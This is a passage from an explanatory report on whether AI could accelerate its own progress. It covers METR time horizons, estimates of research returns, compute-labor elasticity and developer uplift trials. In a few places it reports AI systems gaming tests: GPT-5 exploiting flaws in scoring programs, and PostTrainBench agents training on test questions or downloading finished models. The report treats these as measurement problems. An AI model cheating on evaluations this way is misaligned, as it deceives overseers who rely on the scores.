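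The calculation uses logarithms for trends that had been growing exponentially. AI Impacts found ten events that each produced more than a century of progress at once. The most extreme was nuclear weapons, which were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive. They brought no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost was weak. Large jumps therefore do happen, though rarely, and an invention can be a jump on one measure but not on another.

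AI has shown nothing like this on the ECI. One of the larger recent steps was o1, which scored 142.3 in December 2024, three months after o1-preview scored 135.2. At the earlier pace of 7.9 points a year, that gain would have taken about 11 months, so o1 put the index about eight months ahead of its old trend.

The historical yardstick may be too demanding for AI. A century of progress at 7.9 points a year would be 790 points, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only 24 points apart. A jump worth five years of AI progress would be small compared with that of the Great Eastern, the huge 1858 steamship on AI Impacts' list, but it could still transform AI research. A fast takeoff also doesn't require a jump, because progress can accelerate smoothly.

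### How much of the growth comes from compute

Training compute grew about fivefold a year while these capabilities improved, so part of the improvement must come from hardware and spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute about 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to better algorithms and the rest to training compute. This roughly agrees with Ho and colleagues' finding that software accounts for just over half of the growth on the ECI's scale.

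If horizons double every 196 days and software provides 46% of that growth, software alone would double them about every 14 months. But that assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker instead assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, because researchers need chips for experiments. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, horizons do too, and if compute stops growing, horizons eventually stop growing too.

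Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows, the model forecasts that AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The forecast shows how much could depend on chips, but it isn't evidence against a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the model's assumptions rule one out.

This model does not easily explain the years since 2024, when horizons began growing much faster but the measured growth of training compute did not speed up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* concludes that progress depends less on compute than researchers had thought, because companies gained about two extra years of progress without raising costs any faster than before. The gain came mainly from reinforcement learning, but the compute used for it is poorly documented, so some of the gain that looks like software may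 have come from hardware.

### When the tasks run out

A test can't show the limit of a system's abilities unless the system fails some of the tasks, and METR's 228-task suite had too few hard tasks for the models of 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a very wide interval, and warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval was 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that model's estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20 (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

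Statistical decisions also matter more for estimates of recent models. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The long end of the scale, which now matters most, is therefore the part least based on timing real people.

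Because the suite has few long tasks, training for particular skills can also greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original suite covered the range that mattered for the best models of the time. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which companies train for anyway. Solving one or two more of these tasks would noticeably raise a model's horizon.

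A model can pass a task without doing it by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR found many cases of such cheating when it monitored GPT-5, according to *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR checks for cheating with keyword searches, AI reviewers and several human reviewers. If models get better at cheating faster than METR gets better at catching them, measured time horizons will rise faster than the models' actual abilities.

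### Benchmarks and real work

Even without cheating, an AI system can pass an automatic test with work that is worse than its score suggests, because the test checks only what its designers thought of. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) lists research that found that many AI-written code changes pass the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, but are not good enough for the software project to accept. METR has also found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

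The new METR suite includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so one would expect these weaknesses if recent progress came mainly from that kind of training.

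In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on the ECI. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. This is a small test at one organization, but the work is research, and the 17-point gap between two models with similar ECI scores suggests that the ECI is a loose guide to how useful models are for such work.

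Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizon is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's, so the projected figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 26.7 hours is a projection rather than a measurement, and real employees' requests include some that nobody could fulfill. Even so, ordinary research work clearly includes a lot that benchmark tasks leave out, which matters when using time horizons to infer how much research AI could automate.

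Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If AI systems could always handle real tasks one hundredth as long as benchmark tasks, both horizons would double at the same pace, and benchmarks would overstate only the level of progress. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the difference in growth lasts, benchmarks are overstating the speed of progress too.

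### What could have caused the acceleration

AI-driven research is unlikely to have caused the 2024 break. GPT-4o, one of the best models that spring, had a time horizon of about five minutes. It could help researchers write short pieces of code but could hardly have doubled the pace of the whole field. The invention of reasoning models by human researchers is a better explanation. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses so much compute that companies can no longer expand it quickly. The latest METR fit shows no such slowdown yet.

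Claude Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. It appeared to deliver six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Todd considers four explanations. The result could be chance, since it comes from one model. Anthropic may have made an unusually large training run, which would fit the model's price of about five times its predecessor's. Models may have learned general skills such as planning and correcting their own errors, which would let them finish longer tasks even if research had not sped up. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

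Todd favors chance or a large training run to explain why progress apparently tripled in speed, because the help from AI seems too small. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs compute. If researchers were four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, AI would explain more of the speedup, but Anthropic estimates that even this would not double the speed of progress.

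If AI caused an acceleration, progress should also keep speeding up as each model helps to make the next. ECI scores don't show this so far. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about ten months earlier. That is roughly 14 points a year, no faster than the pace from April 2024 to November 2025, though an error of three points in either score would change the rate by almost four points a year.

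## Estimating returns to research and the limits set by compute

Capability trends show how fast AI has improved while people did most of the research. To judge whether progress would accelerate if AI did all the research, researchers estimate how much progress past research effort has produced. Most of their central estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are above 1 for AI software, so progress would accelerate under full automation. But the estimates can fall well below 1 if research also needs compute that isn't growing.

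### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard formula in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. For AI software it becomes:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast quality rises. The exponent λ is how strongly the pace responds to effort at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β is how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

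growth rate of A = A^(−β) × E^λ

Suppose AI now does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures the efficiency of inference. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the formula gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors named this ratio the returns to research effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). This ratio agrees with the definition in terms of cumulative effort. When λ is 1, A^β grows in proportion to cumulative effort, so A doubles 1/β times each time cumulative effort doubles.

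The example in which progress becomes ten times as fast in a year and a half comes from this formula. Chan and colleagues took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months:

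4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone doesn't determine it. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. With the same r but a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. The evidence for r is therefore more useful for judging whether progress would accelerate than how quickly it would.

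### Estimates from the economy, chess and other software

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of output by the growth of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got 0.32 by a slightly different method. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refitted the data with a model that allows for random fluctuations and got 0.25.

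They also found only weak evidence in the US figures that research affects productivity. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that, for telling λ and β apart, the 67 yearly observations contain about as much information as three independent ones. A test of the hypothesis that effort has no effect gave a p-value of 0.13, so they could not reject it.

Software offers at least one better case, the free chess program Stockfish. Volunteers have improved it since 2013, and they publish their results and their work. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests that volunteers completed each day to check proposed changes. The researchers converted each gain in playing strength into the computing time that would have produced it, counting about 99 rating points as one doubling of efficiency.

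For Stockfish, 255 measurements gave an estimated r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 is only a little more than one standard error away. Dividing growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. This method works when effort and output have both settled into steady exponential growth, or when λ is large, but λ for Stockfish was only 0.39.

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other software, because the data are better, and calls it weak evidence against an explosion. But with a value slightly below 1, progress would slow gradually. With Stockfish's λ and β, each doubling would take 6% longer than the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the tenth would take less than eight months.

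Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling problems) and SAT solvers (programs that search for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions). For each field they had one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started with a very broad assumption, that r had a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37, and updated it using that single rate.

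Ho and Whitfill later used the same method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers. The table gives both sets of results. The intervals for the US economy and chess are calculated from standard errors.

| Field | Measure of effort | Central r | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Researchers | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | Erdil and colleagues |
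| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Vision, reinforcement learning and language models | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |

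Only the intervals for SAT solvers and language models lie entirely above 1. The SAT figure has a weak basis, because Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, from a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The lower end of the language model interval is barely above 1, and the interval covers uncertainty about the exponents but not about whether papers are a good measure of effort.

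### An estimate from OpenAI's own growth

A count of papers leaves out most of the work at AI companies, which publish little of it. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. If software progress has been steady, r equals the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which combines people and compute:

r = growth of efficiency / (s × growth of compute + (1 − s) × growth of staff)

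Here s is the share of research effort that compute supplies. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew by 1.3 log points per year and its staff by 0.85, and they set s at 0.67. They used a growth rate of 1.1 log points per year for efficiency, which is a threefold annual increase. These values give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

The estimate that r is slightly below 1 depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed and very uncertain. If efficiency improved 6-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues found with benchmark scores, r would be about 1.6. At the 10-fold rate that Epoch AI's newsletter gives as its best guess, r would be 2.0, twice the threshold.

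### What the data miss

Ideas spread between fields, so it is hard to know whose effort to count. Language models use residual connections, a way of passing information past some layers of a network, which researchers first developed for computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the work behind that idea, but adding all vision papers would include a lot of work that never helped language models. OpenAI's staff also learn from academic papers, and nobody knows how much compute academics have used in total.

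Leaving out some research effort biases r only if that effort grew at a different rate from the effort counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than staff and compute at AI companies, in which case the OpenAI estimate is too low. For example, if including academia lowered the growth of total effort from 1.15 to 0.8 log points per year, r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4.

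Research effort can also respond to progress, since people may move into a field because it looks promising. Fast progress can then be a cause of greater effort as well as a result of it. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this even in the chess data.

The formula needs figures for progress in inference efficiency, but the estimates for computer vision and language models use training efficiency, and the one for reinforcement learning uses the number of attempts a system needs to learn a task. Training efficiency can stand in for inference efficiency if a company uses the gains to train more capable AI researchers, and if doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume this but call the assumption potentially questionable.

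Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they leave out gains from later training and from better tools around a model. They also leave out the possibility that making models more capable helps research more than running more copies of them. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would do little for research, and Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Both omissions suggest that the true r is higher than estimated.

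Growth in compute biases the estimates the other way. Many software gains appear only at large scale, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger training runs, and r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed.

### How much of research effort is compute

The size of that correction depends partly on how companies divide their research spending between staff and compute. The best-known figures are for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill also made a fuller calculation that counts only research staff, includes the shares employees receive as pay, and covers a broader range of R&D. Compute's share in that calculation was about 75%, and they used the average of the two figures, 67%.

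An input's share of spending shows how much it contributes only if markets are competitive and the company spends efficiently. The share also depends on what counts as research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on all R&D compute that year, including training runs. If salaries were $700 million, compute would be 88% of the combined total, although counting employees' stock as pay would lower that figure.

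The simplest way to combine the two inputs is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each has a fixed percentage effect:

research effort = compute^s × labor^(1−s)

If compute is fixed and AI supplies the labor, effort grows only through the labor term, so acceleration requires (1 − s) × r to be greater than 1. With s at two thirds, Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. The estimate from OpenAI's growth falls to about 0.3. Raising it to 1 would take efficiency gains of about 33-fold a year, more than even Aaron Scher's guess of 20-fold.

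Chan and colleagues use the same estimates without dividing by three. They treat counts of researchers as a measure of labor alone, while Ho and Whitfill treat papers as a measure of labor and compute together. If the counts measure only labor, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from their growing supply of compute. Under either reading, the published values are too high for a period when compute stops growing, unless progress outside pretraining makes up the difference. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores compute limits.

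### Two answers from the same four companies

A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it instead. They used a more general function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight of compute. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, any fixed amount of compute limits F, however many AI researchers a company adds. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

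They inferred σ from how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep costs down uses more compute per employee, and σ is the strength of that response:

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. The wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, the ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's 2024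 spending.

The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and compute per employee rose faster still. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At this estimate, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee, and limits on compute would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can afford:

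experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from small experiments. If a test at one thousandth of frontier scale predicts the full-scale result, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

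The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about the size of a useful experiment. If that size stayed the same while frontier models grew, falling compute prices let companies run many more experiments per researcher, and companies did buy much more compute. If experiments had to grow with frontier models, each one became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace it.

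Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with changes to the data and the method:

| Data or method | σ if experiment size is constant | σ if experiments grow with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

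They describe the results as similar throughout. But when compute prices are calculated differently, the optimistic estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. With a standard error of 0.10, the lower estimate is consistent with a value of 1 but not with one near 2.58.

The pessimistic estimate is even less reliable. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a company can run is constant in their data. They warn that this could make the result "badly wrong". The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so an excellent fit was almost guaranteed.

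The true ratio may be very different from one third. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other R&D compute as on the final training runs of released models. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio changed.

These regressions show why the question about experiment size matters, but they don't settle it. Other evidence is mixed. Josephson found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which supports the pessimistic assumption. But researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these predictions. If AI researchers kept raising x, a company could get more out of the same chips even if only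 frontier-scale results mattered.

### How high the ceiling might be

A σ below 1 sets a limit on the pace of research, but the limit could be far above today's pace. Tom Davidson of Forethought calculated it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). With compute fixed and unlimited AI labor, the function that Whitfill and Wu used gives:

maximum pace relative to today = (1 / compute's share)^(σ / (1 − σ))

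Davidson assumed that compute currently supplies half of research effort. The last column of the table repeats his calculation with the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill use.

| σ | Maximum pace if compute's share is one half | Maximum pace if it is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
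| 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI cited 0.7 for US manufacturing and argued that, at that value, a software-driven explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

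Some of Davidson's reasons concern the economic estimates. These usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labor by many thousands. The estimates also tend to be higher when economists look at longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize production around an input that has become plentiful. A factory might need years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize AI research in days or weeks.

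He also argues that AI research differs from manufacturing because the supply of experiments isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. This doesn't help if only experiments near the frontier are informative, because the frontier model improves too. He gives the most weight to the argument that a company needs only one route to better AI that takes little compute. It could design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early, improve the tools around a model or generate better training data. The ceiling is low only if compute limits all of these routes.

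Davidson also doubts that the ceilings are so low. He thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. These figures are informed guesses, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. They also constrain σ less clearly than he suggests. If compute supplies two thirds of research effort, a σ of 0.83 allows only an eightfold speedup, so even a tenfold speedup would require a higher σ.

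A commenter on Davidson's post objected to the formula itself. Over the 13 years before 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million, while the labor devoted to frontier research grew perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, one of the two should have become almost worthless without more of the other, and that doesn't seem to have happened. The objection is strong if the relevant input is compute, but weaker if it is the number of frontier-scale experiments, because frontier models also grew enormously.

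The value of σ would matter fairly early in an explosion. Suppose compute's share is one half and AI multiplies research labor by 1,000. Research would be about 32 times as fast if σ is 1, and 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83. With 100,000 times the labor, the speedups would be about 316-fold and 20-fold. Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but might do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

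In their Forethought report, Davidson and Daniel Eth assumed a σ of 1, which Davidson now thinks is probably slightly too high. With that value, he considers the returns to software research comfortably high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill use the same σ but get returns below 1. So even without a hard ceiling, whether returns are high enough for an explosion depends on compute's share of research effort and on how much progress the efficiency figures leave out.

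### Whether judgment can replace experiments

Estimates of σ treat all researchers as equally good, but the AI systems in an explosion would also become better researchers. They might improve in particular at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. A team that wastes fewer experiments learns more from the same chips, so better taste works like extra compute. Faster coding doesn't have this effect because the added experiments still have to wait for chips.

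The forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Davidson reports that the median answer was six times as fast. If that is right, differences in skill among current researchers matter a great deal, and AI that surpassed the best of them might speed up progress even more. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the question covered all research skills, not just taste.

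Evidence on the research taste of current AI systems is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work had trouble identifying the most important findings. Very little data exists on how much algorithmic progress speeds up when taste improves, so nobody can say how far better taste could make up for a shortage of chips.

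### Limits on working in parallel

Even with plenty of compute, millions of AI researchers might get in each other's way. The exponent λ only partly accounts for this. Suppose a company went from 2,000 human researchers to the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think a frontier company could run. With the λ of 1.40 from their example, Jones's formula implies that progress would immediately become about 400,000 times as fast. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, it would be 37 times as fast. Chan and colleagues avoid this jump by starting their example at today's pace.

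For any λ above zero, the formula sets no upper limit on the effect of adding researchers. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts infinite progress in no time, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run. Economists have mostly tested the formula on economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so they have little reason to trust it when effort grows ten-thousandfold.

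The economist Phil Trammell tried to fix this in a report that Epoch AI published in July 2026. He suggests, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress may be limited by how well people or AI systems can divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version of the idea, in which the effect of research effort depends on the current quality of software. Adding a huge number of researchers then brings only a limited gain until the software improves.

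This limit could delay an explosion even if r is above 1 and compute is plentiful. It could also make the start of one look like a one-time speed-up, because the first wave of AI researchers would soon reach the limit on parallel work. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly better software raised that limit. Ho and Whitfill note that the extra term makes the formula harder to estimate, and there is little historical evidence to use, because no research workforce has ever grown ten-thousandfold in a few months.

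## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up research

Estimates of r are about research that AI does by itself. For now AI mostly helps people do research, and researchers can already try to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. A randomized trial can show that AI caused a change in speed, but only on tasks small enough to repeat many times. A survey can cover a whole job, but it relies on people knowing how fast they would have worked without AI, and participants in the best-known trial didn't know this.

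### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

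On the 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of 0.84. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Choosing the tasks before the coin flip was important because AI changes what people produce. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, so counting lines would have shown a gain.

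Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their code so well that AI gave them little help. The AI performed poorly on large projects, lacked unwritten knowledge about them and was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. These tools are now far out of date, so the 19% slowdown doesn't indicate how current tools affect speed. The gap between developers' impressions of their speed and their measured times is still a reason to doubt self-reports.

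METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the trial's results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

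The true effect was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

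Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer submits nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one 20-hour task that AI would cut to two hours. The trial would measure a 4% saving. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 19, an uplift of about 2. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

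An outside reanalysis gives some evidence of the problem. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The work had also become harder to time, since developers often did something else while an AI agent ran.

In METR's newest design, every participant uses AI. The pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot is closer to AI research than the earlier trials were, but it covers only one task with an easily measured result. Because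 it compares one model with another, it also can't measure the total uplift from AI. Repeating it with each new generation of models could show whether uplift keeps rising.

### AI against human experts

Other tests give AI systems and human experts the same research tasks and compare the results. METR's RE-Bench (2024) used research engineering tasks about a day long. According to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI systems had not surpassed experts on eight-hour tasks at that time.

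*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. Agents had ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark. They had internet access but no starter code or training data, so they had to plan and run the whole process themselves. The test used four small models and seven benchmarks.

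The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average score of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. But the untrained models reached 18.1% when shown a few worked examples, so part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models how to format an answer.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap to the official version, which scored 44.8%. The best agent in the original test closed 36% of the gap, but that figure is an average over all four models. The newer agent beat the official version at calling software functions, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, where the official version got 49.2%.

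The comparison with human teams is loose because companies use thousands of chip-hours for post-training and want a model that is good at many things, while the agents had ten hours and a single target. Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. An AI judge checked for cheating and gave any run it caught the untrained model's score, but any cheating it missed would inflate the results.

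These tests show that AI can do a growing share of research engineering on its own when a computer can score the result. They don't test the choice of what to work on, and they don't measure how much faster a research organization becomes when it uses AI for the parts AI does well.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Suppose AI makes 60% of a research job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 hours for the unchanged work and 6 for the rest. At 46 hours, it is about 2.2 times as fast:

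total speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f / s) = 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how much faster it makes that work. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup would be only 2.5. To make the whole job ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of it.

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they tend to do more of the tasks that have become faster. METR (2026) shows that, if people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value is at least as large as the speedup on their old mix of tasks, here 2.2-fold, and at most as large as the speedup on their new mix.

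Where it falls between the two depends on how well the faster work can replace the slower work. This is an elasticity of substitution again, but between tasks rather than between labor and compute. A standard formula, which the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) also uses, gives:

gain in value = [f × s^(σ−1) + 1 − f]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes s^f. The table applies it to the same example.

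| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Share of time on the faster work afterwards | Gain in value | Time saved on the new mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 2.2-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 32% | 2.9-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 1 | 60% | 4.0-fold | 6.4-fold |
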